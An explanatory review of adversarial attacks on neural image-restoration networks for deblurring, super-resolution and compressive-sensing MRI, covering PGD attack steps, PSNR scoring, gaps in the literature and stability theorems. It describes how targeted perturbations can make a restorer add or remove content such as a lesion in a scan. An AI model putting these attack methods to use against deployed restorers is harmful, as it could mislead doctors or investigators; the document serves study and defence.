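# Adversarial robustness of image restoration: deblurring, super-resolution and compressive sensing

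## Image restoration and how it can be attacked

Image restoration recovers a clean image from a degraded one. The degradation may come from a moving camera that blurs the image, a sensor with too few pixels, or a scanner that takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Surveillance, medical imaging and remote sensing all rely on restoration, and the best current methods are neural networks trained on large collections of images. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a network's output stays correct when someone makes a small change to the input to spoil it. People or other programs may treat a restored image as evidence of what was in front of the camera. A successful attack can visibly ruin that image or make it look clean but show the wrong content.

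### The forward model

Most of the literature describes the degradation with one equation:

y = Ax + n

Here x is the clean image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the observation and n is noise. A is the forward operator, which describes mathematically what the camera or scanner does to the image. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (Tachella and Davies, 2026) puts a wide range of imaging problems into this form, from denoising, where A changes nothing, to magnetic resonance imaging. Deblurring, super-resolution and compressive sensing use the same equation with different forward operators.

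In deblurring, A is a convolution. Each pixel of y is a weighted average of the pixels around the same spot in x, and the blur kernel is the small grid that holds the weights. Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, worked with kernels between 13×13 and 27×27 pixels. One kernel describes the whole picture only if the blur is uniform; someone walking through an otherwise still scene has a blur of their own. Non-blind deblurring means that the restorer receives the kernel along with y. Blind deblurring has to manage with y alone, which is harder, because many pairs of kernel and image give the same blurred picture. (One such pair is always available: no blur at all, and a scene that really was that soft.)

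In super-resolution, the degradation is a blur followed by subsampling, which keeps only some of the pixels. The usual benchmark shrinks images fourfold in each direction with bicubic interpolation, a standard smooth resizing rule, so y has one pixel for every sixteen in x.

In compressive sensing, the matrix A has far fewer rows than the image has pixels. Each row gives one measurement, a weighted sum of pixel values that can span the entire image. *Compressive Sensing* (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026) describes the idea as acquiring a compressed version of a signal directly, instead of the older practice of measuring everything and compressing afterwards. The weights are typically random, and so far mathematicians have proved recovery from the minimal number of measurements only for random schemes.

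### Two images, one observation

If A averages the pixels of a two-pixel image, the images (100, 100) and (40, 160) both give the observation y = 100. Adding any amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves y unchanged, and these changes make up the null space of A.

That is a small example of super-resolution, and similar examples exist for deblurring and compressive sensing. A blur that replaces both pixels with their average turns either image into (100, 100). A single compressive measurement equal to twice the first pixel minus the second gives 100 for both (100, 100) and (120, 140). There is always a null space when there are fewer measurements than pixels.

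Real blur kernels seldom remove a pattern completely. *Injecting Measurement Information Yields a Fast and Noise-Robust Diffusion-Based Inverse Problem Solver* (2025) explains that a blur can often be inverted in theory by dividing the Fourier transform of y by that of the kernel. But this division is numerically unstable because it magnifies any noise in y where the kernel's transform is close to zero.

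So the restorer needs some prior knowledge of what images look like. Compressive sensing shows most clearly how this helps. Suppose that x has at most s nonzero entries. Two different images like this can give the same y only if their difference, which has at most 2s nonzero entries, lies in the null space of A. If the null space contains no such difference, the sparse solution is unique. Chou and colleagues show that this requires at least 2s measurements. Recovery takes more measurements and stronger conditions on A when there is noise or the images are only roughly sparse.

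Some restoration problems rely on the prior much more than others. Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026), in *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, order problems by how far apart two realistic images can be while both still fit the data. Deblurring with a known kernel is at the easy end, where noise is the main difficulty. Mild super-resolution and compressed-sensing MRI come next, since the data and the prior together nearly determine the answer. In extreme super-resolution, several quite different images fit the data, so the restorer has to make up content. This matters for attacks because content invented in the null space does not affect y, so degrading the restored image again and comparing it with the observation will not reveal it.

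### How learned restorers work

Training usually starts from clean images. The developer degrades each image x with a known A, feeds the degraded image y to the network, and adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to x. With squared error as the loss, the ideal output is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. This averaging is one reason such networks tend to produce smooth images.

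A direct network maps its input to its output in a single pass. Many blind deblurring and super-resolution networks take y directly as input. If the measurements do not form a picture, as in compressive sensing, the usual approach is to map them back to image space first, for instance by multiplying y by the transpose of A, and then use the network to clean up the result.

An unfolding network copies the steps of an iterative algorithm, one step per stage. In the simplest version, which Tachella and Davies write out, stage k does this:

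xₖ₊₁ = φₖ( xₖ − τ Aᵀ(Axₖ − y) )

The term Axₖ − y is the difference between the measurements the current estimate would produce and those the instrument recorded. Multiplying by Aᵀ turns this difference into a correction to the image, τ scales the correction, and the small network φₖ then makes the corrected estimate look more like a natural image. ISTA-Net was an early example of this design for compressive sensing, according to *Dual-Path Hyperprior Informed Deep Unfolding Network for Image Compressive Sensing* (2026), and researchers are still developing it. *Newton Deep Unfolding for Compressed Sensing* (2026) replaces the plain gradient correction with a Newton-type one, and *Learned Score-Based Turbo Message Passing for Compressive Image Recovery* (2026) builds a pre-trained generative model into each layer. Because every stage uses y, an attacker who changes y affects all of them.

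Generative restorers aim for realistic detail. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains the restorer against a second network that learns to distinguish restored images from real ones, which rewards sharp texture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. To restore a particular picture, the process must be guided towards y. Diffusion Posterior Sampling, one method that Denker and colleagues tested, corrects the image at each step so that it agrees better with y. Some super-resolution models instead take the low-resolution picture as an extra input.

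Diffusion is now the main approach in this family. *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?* (Yin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 systems, 13 of them diffusion-based. Human raters found that diffusion models and general image generators sometimes added too much detail, while GANs and networks trained for pixel accuracy never did. Older designs are still in use. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with 31 teams in which pre-trained transformers remained the dominant backbone, often as the first of two stages, with a generative model adding texture in the second.

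### Peak signal-to-noise ratio

Most robustness results come in decibels of PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. Yan (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, gives the standard definition:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for ordinary 8-bit images, and MSE is the mean of the squared pixel differences between two images. If the root-mean-square error is 8 grey levels, MSE is 64, MAX²/MSE is 65,025/64, or about 1,016, and the PSNR is 30.1 dB. Doubling the error to 16 levels lowers the PSNR by about 6 dB.

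A common perturbation budget lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the range, which keeps the PSNR between the altered input and the original at or above about 30 dB. *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats two images as visually identical if the PSNR between them is above 30 dB. This is a rough convention at best, because PSNR averages the error over the whole image. If an attack changes a 20×20 patch of a 256×256 image by 100 grey levels and leaves the rest alone, the PSNR is still about 30 dB, even though a patch that size can hold a digit on a road sign.

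PSNR is also a poor measure of realism. In the 2026 contest, one team ranked first on both PSNR and a perceptual quality score, but the runner-up on perceptual quality ranked 25th on PSNR, at 25.61 dB. A generative restorer can therefore have a low PSNR even when it is not under attack.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Against a classifier the attacker's goal is simple: change the label. A restorer has no label to change. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Image Destruction*, therefore define the goal for networks that output images as the largest possible distance between the output before the attack and the output after it. Write f for the restorer, δ for the perturbation and ε for the budget. The untargeted attack is then

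maximise ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a desired output image t and minimises ‖f(y + δ) − t‖ within the same perturbation budget. The target might be another person's face, or the same street with a different number on the speed-limit sign. Gandikota and colleagues tried both.

In compressive sensing, attacks usually perturb the measurements, which nobody looks at. "Imperceptible" therefore has no clear meaning, and the limit on the perturbation's size needs another justification, such as the instrument's noise level.

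The standard tool for solving these problems is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made central to both attacking and training classifiers. One PGD step for a restorer goes as follows.

1. Run the restorer on y + δ and compute the distance that the attack is trying to increase.
2. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to every input pixel. Keep only its sign, which tells whether brightening or darkening the pixel does more harm.
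3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. Project: cut any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and bring pixel values below 0 or above 255 back into range.

With a budget of 8 grey levels and a step of 2, a pixel with an original value of 120 and a current perturbation of +7 gets a perturbation of +9 if the gradient is positive. The projection cuts the perturbation to +8, so the pixel ends at 128. A pixel with an original value of 3, a perturbation of −2 and a negative gradient would go to −1, but clipping sets it to 0, which is a change of −3 from the original. A targeted attack uses the distance to t and moves against the gradient.

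At δ = 0 the two outputs in the untargeted problem are identical, so the distance between them is at its minimum and the gradient gives no useful direction. The attack can avoid this by starting from a small random perturbation. Many diffusion restorers also complicate the attack by drawing fresh random numbers on each run. Yan describes the usual remedy for randomised models, which is to average the gradient over several runs.

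PGD may not find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested it on classifiers, restarting it 100,000 times on each of several small test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Dai and Jiang (2026), in *RefSR-Adv*, instead attacked super-resolution networks that take a second, high-resolution reference photo as a source of texture, and perturbed only that photo. On one of these networks, DATSR, the attack reduced PSNR by 5.61 dB after 10 steps, 10.64 dB after 50 and 12.00 dB after 100. The damage was still growing when they stopped, so figures of this kind are best read as lower bounds on the damage an attacker could do.

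### Which image to compare with

Researchers measure damage against three different images: the clean image x, the model's own unattacked output f(y), and the target t. Results measured against different images cannot be converted into one another.

Suppose a restorer's normal output has a PSNR of 27 dB against the clean image, and an attack shifts that output by a root-mean-square 8 grey levels. The PSNR between the attacked and unattacked outputs is then 30 dB, where it would be infinite without the attack. The PSNR against the clean image falls from 27 dB to roughly 25.3 dB, if the old and new errors are unrelated. Papers would therefore report the same attack as "30 dB under attack" or "a loss of 1.7 dB", depending on which reference image they used.

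Comparing the attacked output with the unattacked output is the practical choice for the attacker, who normally has no clean image. It also separates the effect of the perturbation from the errors that the restorer makes anyway. However, a network that outputs the same grey rectangle for every input is perfectly stable by this measure, and Yan points out that training a denoiser for smoothness alone can lead to such a solution. Comparison with the clean image exposes this failure and is the better measure when the accuracy of the restored picture matters.

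Papers differ in which image they use as the reference for computing the attack and for scoring the damage. In their 2019 super-resolution work, Choi and colleagues used the unattacked output for both. Gandikota and colleagues also pushed the result away from the unattacked output, but scored the damage against the true image, as did Dai and Jiang. Yan used the true image for both, which assumes a better-informed attacker.

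Measuring closeness to the target only makes sense for targeted attacks, and it needs a baseline. If the target is the next frame of the same video, the unattacked output may already resemble it closely. A targeted attack should be judged by whether the attacked output is closer to the target than to the true image.

### What the attacker needs to know

PGD as described above is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. Such access is plausible for restoration because many of the networks in these studies can be downloaded publicly. The white-box setting is also the right one for finding out how badly a network can fail.

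An attacker without the weights can compute a perturbation on a substitute network and apply it to the real one, which is called a transfer attack. Another option is to query the real network many times and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. Transfer tends to weaken the effect. In tests on 100 photographs with a budget of 8/255, Choi and colleagues compared the attacked and unattacked outputs of the super-resolution network EDSR. They measured 16.14 dB when they computed the perturbations on EDSR itself and 30.57 dB when they computed them on a different network, RCAN. Perturbations transferred much better between some other pairs of networks, so keeping a model secret gives only partial protection.

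A universal attack uses one perturbation for every image. The attacker maximises the average damage over a collection of images, with the same sign-and-clip steps as before, and can then add the perturbation to new images without further computation. Choi and colleagues found this slightly less damaging than a perturbation made for each image. The attacker may compute a universal perturbation on the real network or on a substitute.

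### Adversarial perturbation and random noise

Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. In a 2021 comparison, Choi and colleagues divided the PSNR of the perturbed input by the PSNR of the resulting output, each measured against its unperturbed version. A ratio of 1 means that the input and output are degraded equally. Uniform random noise scored close to 1, while gradient-based attacks scored well above 1 on every task except denoising.

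Dai and Jiang found a wider gap in reference-based super-resolution. Random noise at the 8/255 level in the reference photo lowered the output quality of four networks by 0.01 to 0.20 dB, while their attack at the same level lowered it by 3.56 to 10.64 dB.

Even denoisers, which are built to remove noise, perform worse on adversarial noise than on random noise when the attack is adapted to denoising. Yan tested a denoising network on a standard set of 12 greyscale images, keeping the total strength of the noise at 15 grey levels. The network reached 32.78 dB with purely Gaussian noise, but only 26.25 dB when an attack supplied 7 of the 15 levels and random noise supplied the rest.

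Geometry explains much of this. A perturbation to a 256×256 greyscale image is a vector with 65,536 coordinates, one per pixel, and only a few directions may do serious damage. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its component along any one of them is typically about 1/256 of its total length, whereas PGD can put a large share of the perturbation budget into the damaging directions.

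## Why research concentrated on classification and detection

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that tiny perturbations could fool image classifiers. Later papers cite no attack on a restoration network before one in 2018, and restoration has received less attention than classification since. Yan's 2022 thesis called the subject under-explored, and other researchers still described it in similar terms in 2026.

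### Yan's claim

In the recommendations for future research (section 5.2 of the thesis), Yan wrote that existing papers mainly deal with "semantic-level tasks, such as classification and detection", where the output describes what is in the image. Yan called the robustness of models for denoising, deblurring, super-resolution and compressive sensing "still under-explored".

The same passage explains why good attacks on restoration are hard to design. Researchers usually assume that image noise averages to zero, and the weights of a blur kernel are normally nonnegative and have certain symmetries. A realistic attack has to respect these properties, but attacks borrowed from classification do not.

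"Under-explored" could mean that restoration has been studied much less than classification, which nobody seems to dispute. The thesis itself has one research chapter on denoisers and two on classifiers. The word could also mean that hardly anyone had attacked restoration models at all, which can be checked against the publications up to 2022.

### Attacks published before the thesis

Yin, Zhang and colleagues attacked a super-resolution network in *When Deep Fool Meets Deep Prior* (2018). Choi and colleagues published a larger super-resolution study in 2019.

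Research had also started by then on medical scanners, including fast MRI, which is a form of compressive sensing. Antun, Renna and colleagues perturbed the inputs of MRI networks in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction* (2019). Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) perturbed the measurements directly, and trained a reconstruction network against a second network that generated the perturbations. Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020) looked for tiny features that MRI networks fail to recover. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2022) attacked networks for both MRI and CT, and checked whether a classifier would misclassify the damaged reconstructions.

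The broadest study before the thesis was the 2021 comparison by Choi and colleagues, which covered 16 models for five tasks that turn one image into another. Nine of the models were for denoising, deblurring or super-resolution. The rest coloured greyscale pictures or translated between kinds of image, such as horses and zebras.

By the end of 2021, at least one attack had been published for each of the four tasks on Yan's list, but coverage was very uneven. Super-resolution had several studies, while deblurring had a single network in the 2021 comparison.

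Yan's thesis cites both papers by Choi and colleagues, but Yan objected that they took their attacks directly from classification. Yan claimed more narrowly that nobody had yet designed an attack specifically for denoising. The thesis cites none of the four MRI and CT papers, so it offers no real evidence that compressive sensing was under-explored.

### Papers that missed earlier work

Choi and colleagues attacked a deblurring network called DeepDeblur in 2021. The result was easy to overlook because DeepDeblur was one of 16 models in a paper whose title mentions only "image-to-image models". In October 2022, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated such attacks on deblurring. They went much further on deblurring than Choi and colleagues, using targeted attacks and testing networks that are given the blur kernel.

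Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) made a similar oversight in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*. They wrote that only Choi and colleagues had explored attacks on super-resolution, which leaves out the 2018 attack. They also wrote that nobody had investigated whether these attacks transfer between super-resolution networks, although the 2019 study they cite includes such tests.

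The reference lists of three papers from 2021 and 2022 show who was reading whom.

| Paper | Cites the 2018 super-resolution attack | Cites the 2019 super-resolution study | Cites the 2021 five-task comparison | MRI and CT attack papers cited, of the four above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues (2021) | yes | yes | (is this paper) | 0 |
| Yan (2022) | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Gandikota and colleagues (2022) | no | yes | no | 4 |

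Computer-vision and inverse-problems researchers seem to form two largely separate groups here. The second group includes mathematicians and medical-imaging specialists who study how to recover images from measurements. Gandikota and colleagues read both literatures, while the other two papers stay within computer vision. Conversely, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, review earlier work on medical images and inverse problems at some length but mention no attack on super-resolution or deblurring.

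Vocabulary may be part of the reason. Inverse-problems papers often use "instability" or "worst-case risk" where computer-vision papers use "adversarial attacks". *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026), for example, describes training a reconstruction network to minimise its worst-case error over a set of permitted perturbations. Its test problems include deblurring and CT. This is close to adversarial training, but a search for "adversarial attack" could easily miss it.

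A handful of papers is a small sample, and the split doesn't explain everything. Huang and colleagues missed a paper on their own task.

### Why classifiers came first

The best-documented reason is that success against a classifier is easy to measure. Buğday and colleagues write that the vast majority of attack research on medical images concerns classification, and call it the most straightforward setting because the misclassification rate shows how well an attack works. However, Vasilescu, Neacșu and Faur (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing*, point out that there is no general formula for deciding when an attack on an image output has succeeded. Choi and colleagues had the same problem in 2021, so they devised their ratio of input and output PSNR.

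A PSNR threshold would not solve this. Brightening a whole image by 8 grey levels gives a PSNR of about 30 dB but would hardly mislead anyone, and Yan makes the same point about adding a constant. Buğday and colleagues made MRI networks draw a short white line in the middle of scans that contained no such line. For one network on brain scans, the attacked and unattacked reconstructions had an average PSNR of 41.72 dB. The false line is a much smaller change by PSNR, but it might matter much more to a doctor.

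The choice of measure can also change which models look most vulnerable. Choi and colleagues found image-translation networks more vulnerable than super-resolution networks when they used PSNR. The order reversed when they used structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and texture.

Clear outcomes probably drew researchers to detection as well. A detector either finds the person in the picture or misses them, and Yan cites work on a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from person detectors. Buğday and colleagues discuss only classification, so applying their explanation to detection is an inference.

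Classification also had shared tools. In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks, one of which doesn't need the model's weights. It counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so researchers could compare a new defence with many earlier ones using the same test.

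Yan's thesis shows the practical effect of this. To test a modified classifier, Yan ran two of AutoAttack's components on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and reported that robust accuracy rose from 44.00% to 46.20%. To test the denoisers, Yan first had to develop an attack suited to the task.

Such tools plausibly kept people working on classification, though nobody appears to have shown it. There is no technical obstacle to building a similar tool for restoration that runs several attacks and reports the lowest PSNR for each image. *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration* (2024) already describes testing four attacks familiar from classification, two of them gradient-based, on networks that clean up photographs from cameras under a phone's display.

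The computation needed to attack restoration models may also have mattered. Gandikota and colleagues tested an iterative deblurring network at 50 steps, but computed the perturbations on a 10-step version because attacking the longer one took too much computation. Huang and colleagues found that the time and memory needed for a standard super-resolution attack rose steeply with the enlargement factor. Enlarging an image 30 times in each direction turns every input pixel into 900 output pixels, and the attack has to compute gradients through all of them. Neither group gives this as the reason for the shortage of research, so it is also an inference.

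People may also have thought of restoration as harmless preprocessing. *The Double-edged Sword of Data-driven Super-Resolution* (2026) gives this idea some support by calling super-resolution before classification or detection a "previously unexplored attack surface". Its attack is in the network's weights, so the attacker doesn't have to change the input image. A follow-up by the same team, *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026), calls learned preprocessing a stealthy way to attack the models that depend on it.

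These statements suggest that security researchers neglected preprocessing, but not that anyone had judged it safe. The danger was known early on. Choi and colleagues cite the 2018 super-resolution attack as an example of how an attacker could make a whole system malfunction through its restoration step.

Finally, people may blame a bad restoration on a difficult input. Dai and Jiang describe unrealistic artefacts as inevitable in ordinary super-resolution because the small image lacks the necessary information. A classifier that labels a clear photograph of a cat as a lorry has obviously gone wrong, but a smeared face in an enlarged security-camera frame looks like what one would expect from a poor camera. This explanation is the most speculative, and there seems to be no direct evidence that it slowed research.

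### The missing benchmark

There appears to be no published survey of adversarial robustness in image restoration, no count of papers by task, and no common leaderboard. Researchers who call the field under-explored are therefore relying on their own reading of the literature, which has sometimes been incomplete.

Without a benchmark, each group also chooses its own perturbation budget and its own way of scoring the damage.

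| Paper | Task | Largest permitted change | Image used to score the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues (2021) | five image-to-image tasks | 8/255 per pixel in the main tests | unattacked output |
| Gandikota and colleagues (2022) | deblurring | 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 per pixel | clean image, plus the target in targeted attacks |
| Vasilescu and colleagues (2025) | dehazing | 1/255 and 4/255 per pixel, or any change to 1 or 8 pixels | clean image |
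| Dai and Jiang (2026) | super-resolution with a reference photo | 8/255 per pixel of the reference photo | clean image |
| Buğday and colleagues (2026) | MRI reconstruction | 0.000001 per value in the raw scanner data | unattacked output |

The PSNR figures in these papers are not a reliable way to rank the five tasks, because a stronger attack could make one network look worse than another even if both groups used the same budget.

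*CosPGD* (2023) introduced a variant of the PGD attack for networks that predict a value at every pixel. Under short runs of ordinary PGD, a deblurring network called NAFNet looked about as robust as one called Baseline. It took 20 steps of PGD to show that NAFNet was weaker, but only 3 steps of CosPGD. A leaderboard based on short PGD runs could therefore have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

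*Beware of Aliases* (2024) may come closest to a common test procedure. It reports results for several deblurring networks under CosPGD and PGD after 5, 10 and 20 steps, so readers can see whether the damage is still growing. But it is a single paper's comparison, with no ongoing way to submit new models.

Image-quality assessment, a neighbouring field, does have a benchmark that is open to new submissions. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin and colleagues (2025) tested 30 defences against 14 attacks on nine image-quality metrics, which are programs that rate how good a picture looks without comparing it to the original. They note that existing comparisons of defences mostly concern object classification. An image-quality metric outputs a single score, so the benchmark was probably easier to build than one for restored images would be.

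### Gap claims in 2025 and 2026

Research on restoration has grown since the thesis. In 2023, *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* still contrasted the "extensively studied" robustness of recognition with "a few works" on restoration. In February 2024, the paper on under-display cameras listed attacks on rain removal, super-resolution, dehazing, deblurring and reflection removal. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models* (2026) covers four families of denoiser and reports that most of the models are very vulnerable.

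Many of the gaps researchers now point to are narrow. The under-display paper claims only that nobody had studied robust networks for that type of camera. Vasilescu and colleagues call theirs one of the first robustness studies of dehazing, and cite an earlier attack on it. Dai and Jiang discuss four earlier papers on attacks against ordinary super-resolution, and claim to be the first to attack the reference photo. Claims this specific suggest that the obvious experiments have been done for some tasks. Researchers also have an incentive to find a gap, because a paper needs something new.

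In March 2025, Huang and colleagues made the broader claim that comprehensive work on attacks against super-resolution was still lacking. This is a reasonable opinion about how thorough the research is, but they make it less convincing by describing the earlier work as a single preliminary effort.

In *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the broadest recent claim of neglect, calling attack and defence "critically underexplored" in restoration, especially for brightening dark photographs. Their "attack" adds realistic sensor noise to training images, and they state that it involves no gradient-based attacker. Their review of attacks and defences doesn't discuss the existing attacks on super-resolution, deblurring or MRI. The claim is mainly about training with physically realistic noise,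 so it is weak evidence about how well researchers have covered adversarial perturbations.

The lack of adversarial tests in some new papers is better evidence of a gap. *Newton Deep Unfolding for Compressed Sensing*, from September 2026, concludes that its network has "strong robustness". Its robustness tests used only random noise, either Gaussian or salt-and-pepper (which sets scattered values to an extreme), even though researchers had been running adversarial attacks on MRI reconstruction since 2019.

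The random-noise results are less impressive than the paper's conclusion suggests. With one measurement for every ten pixels, the new network scored 29.46 dB on a standard image set without noise and 23.83 dB at the Gaussian noise level that the paper highlights, a loss of 5.63 dB. The best competing network at that noise level scored 23.39 dB, only 0.44 dB less. No competitor scored above 28.48 dB without noise, so the best competitor under noise lost at most 5.09 dB. The new network still scored higher under noise, but its score fell more.

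## What mathematics proves about stability

An attack experiment shows how badly one attack damaged one network, while a theorem can cover every attack, or every possible restorer, as long as its assumptions hold. The main theorems about image restoration show that certain combinations of accuracy, realism and stability are impossible.

### A single frequency

An image is a sum of stripe patterns, called frequencies, of different widths and directions. A uniform blur multiplies each frequency by its own factor h and usually weakens fine stripes the most. If h = 0.01 at some frequency, stripes with an amplitude of 50 grey levels in the clean image have an amplitude of 0.5 in the blurred one.

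Dividing by h restores the stripes exactly, but it also magnifies everything else at that frequency 100 times. If an attacker adds stripes of half a grey level, too faint to see, the restored image will contain false stripes of 50 grey levels.

Regularisation limits the damage. Instead of solving hz = y for the restored amplitude z, the restorer minimises (hz − y)² + λz², where λ sets the penalty on large values. The solution is

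z = y · h / (h² + λ)

With λ = 0.001, the restorer multiplies y by 0.01/0.0011, or about 9, so the attacker's stripes end up at about 4.5 grey levels. But the true stripes also end up at about 4.5 grey levels, only 9% of their original strength.

| λ | Magnification of a perturbation | Share of the true detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

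The true and false stripes have the same frequency, so a linear restorer scales them by the same factor. To keep a fraction k of the detail, it must magnify perturbations by a factor of k/h.

The Lipschitz constant of a restorer is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For exact inversion, this is 1 divided by the smallest h. For the regularised filter, it is at most 1/(2√λ), or about 16 when λ = 0.001, and the filter reaches that value where h is about 0.03. An attacker therefore does best by targeting a moderately faint frequency, since the filter largely suppresses the faintest ones. Raj and colleagues found that adversarial training of a linear reconstruction produces a similar filter on the singular values of A.

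This arithmetic doesn't show that any particular deblurring program is fragile. Its developer can choose any row of the table, but no row combines full detail with low noise magnification. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse the same trade-off for neural networks on linear problems that are not underdetermined, where the difficulty is magnified noise rather than missing measurements.

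Unlike the filter, a neural network can use the rest of the picture. If the coarse frequencies clearly show a printed letter, the network can fill in the letter's sharp edges without recovering them from the faint part of y. This fails when two realistic images differ only in the faint part.

### Two images with almost the same measurements

Suppose that the restorer f recovers two clean images x and x′ from their measurements, each to within an error e. By the triangle inequality,

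‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖

The first and last terms on the right are at most e, so the two outputs differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2e. The two inputs differ by ‖A(x − x′)‖. Dividing the first number by the second gives

Lipschitz constant of f ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2e) / ‖A(x − x′)‖

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves essentially this result, using a single small number for both the error and the difference in measurements. "Kernel" here means the null space. The theorem holds for any continuous restorer, whether or not it uses a neural network.

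Suppose x and x′ differ only in the stripes from the earlier example, so they are 50 apart and their measurements are 0.5 apart. If the restorer recovers both to within 5, its outputs are at least 40 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 40/0.5 = 80. This lower bound falls to 20 if the error is 20, and to zero if the error is 25. A restorer can reach zero by returning the average of the two images for both inputs, which makes it perfectly stable but gives an error of 25 on each image.

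If x − x′ lies exactly in the null space, x and x′ produce the same input. A deterministic restorer then gives the same output for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them.

The theorem also covers inconsistent restorers. If f recovers x well but returns a very different image from nearly the same measurements, f must again have a large Lipschitz constant near Ax.

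On its own, the theorem shows only that a restorer can't be stable if it is accurate on both images. It becomes evidence that a deployed model is fragile once someone finds such a pair and shows that the model restores both well. This test requires the forward operator and the two images, but not the model's weights.

Training can make a network unstable, because a very small training error means that the network recovers all its training images well, including any two that differ greatly but have nearly the same measurements. A network with a built-in limit on its Lipschitz constant has to restore at least one image of such a pair badly. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate this trade-off between accuracy and stability with three networks trained on the same images, one without noise in the measurements and two with different amounts of it. The measurements covered about 17% of each image's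 Fourier coefficients. Training with more noise made the networks more stable but less accurate.

A reconstruction method can be both accurate and stable if no two very different realistic images produce nearly the same measurements. In compressive sensing, suitable conditions on the measurement matrix A rule out such pairs among sparse images, so a method that relies on sparsity can be both. Whether such pairs exist among brain scans or street scenes depends on the images and the measurements.

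### False and missing detail

Let x be a scan of a healthy brain, and x′ the same scan with a small lesion that barely affects the measurements. If the network restores both scans well, an attacker can make a lesion appear in the output for x by adding A(x′ − x) to its measurements. Subtracting A(x′ − x) from the measurements of x′ makes the real lesion disappear. Both outputs would look like ordinary scans and agree with the altered measurements.

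A network can make the same mistake without an attacker, even if it is stable. Another theorem by Gottschling and colleagues assumes that the network restores x plus a detail to within δ, and that the measurements of the detail alone have size at most δ. Given the measurements of x without the detail, the network returns x plus the detail, with an error of at most (1 + 2L)δ, where L is its Lipschitz constant. For L = 5 and δ = 0.1 this error is at most 1.1, so a detail of size 10 would be plainly visible in the output. Stability contributes to this mistake, because the two inputs are almost equal and a stable network has to give almost equal outputs.

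To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a network to recover a brain image into which they had inserted drawings of Mickey Mouse and a thumb. The measurements, a fifth of the full number, didn't register Mickey Mouse but registered the thumb clearly. When the network received measurements of the image without the drawings, it added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to false lesions, because the researchers put the drawing into the training data themselves.

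An MRI scan of 256×256 pixels with a quarter of the usual measurements has a null space of 49,152 dimensions, out of 65,536. This leaves a lot of room for false detail, because adding any image from the null space doesn't change the measurements. But most directions in that space look nothing like real scans, so the dimension alone is a poor guide to the risk of realistic false detail.

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) consider only realistic images. For a given observation, they take all the realistic images that could have produced it, allowing for noise, and compute the largest distance between any two of them. If a restorer's outputs are always realistic and consistent with the measurements, it can't transfer a false detail larger than the greatest such distance over all observations. But a restorer will transfer some small false details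 if it is too stable, or if its outputs fit the measurements and vary too little.

These bounds depend on the forward operator, the noise level and the set of realistic images, but not on the restorer. They therefore measure how ambiguous a task is, which helps to decide whether a scan contains enough information. In practice someone has to supply the set of realistic images, usually as a finite sample, and a sample without rare diseases could make the task look safer than it is.

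### How often failures occur

The null-space bound guarantees that a damaging perturbation exists, but not how likely one is to occur by chance. Gottschling and colleagues address this likelihood in further theorems, which they summarise by writing that instabilities and false details "are not rare events", though the theorems are weaker than that phrase suggests.

Because f is continuous, every perturbation close enough to a damaging one is also damaging. Any random noise that can take all values therefore has a positive probability of causing the failure, but that probability could be one in ten or one in a trillion.

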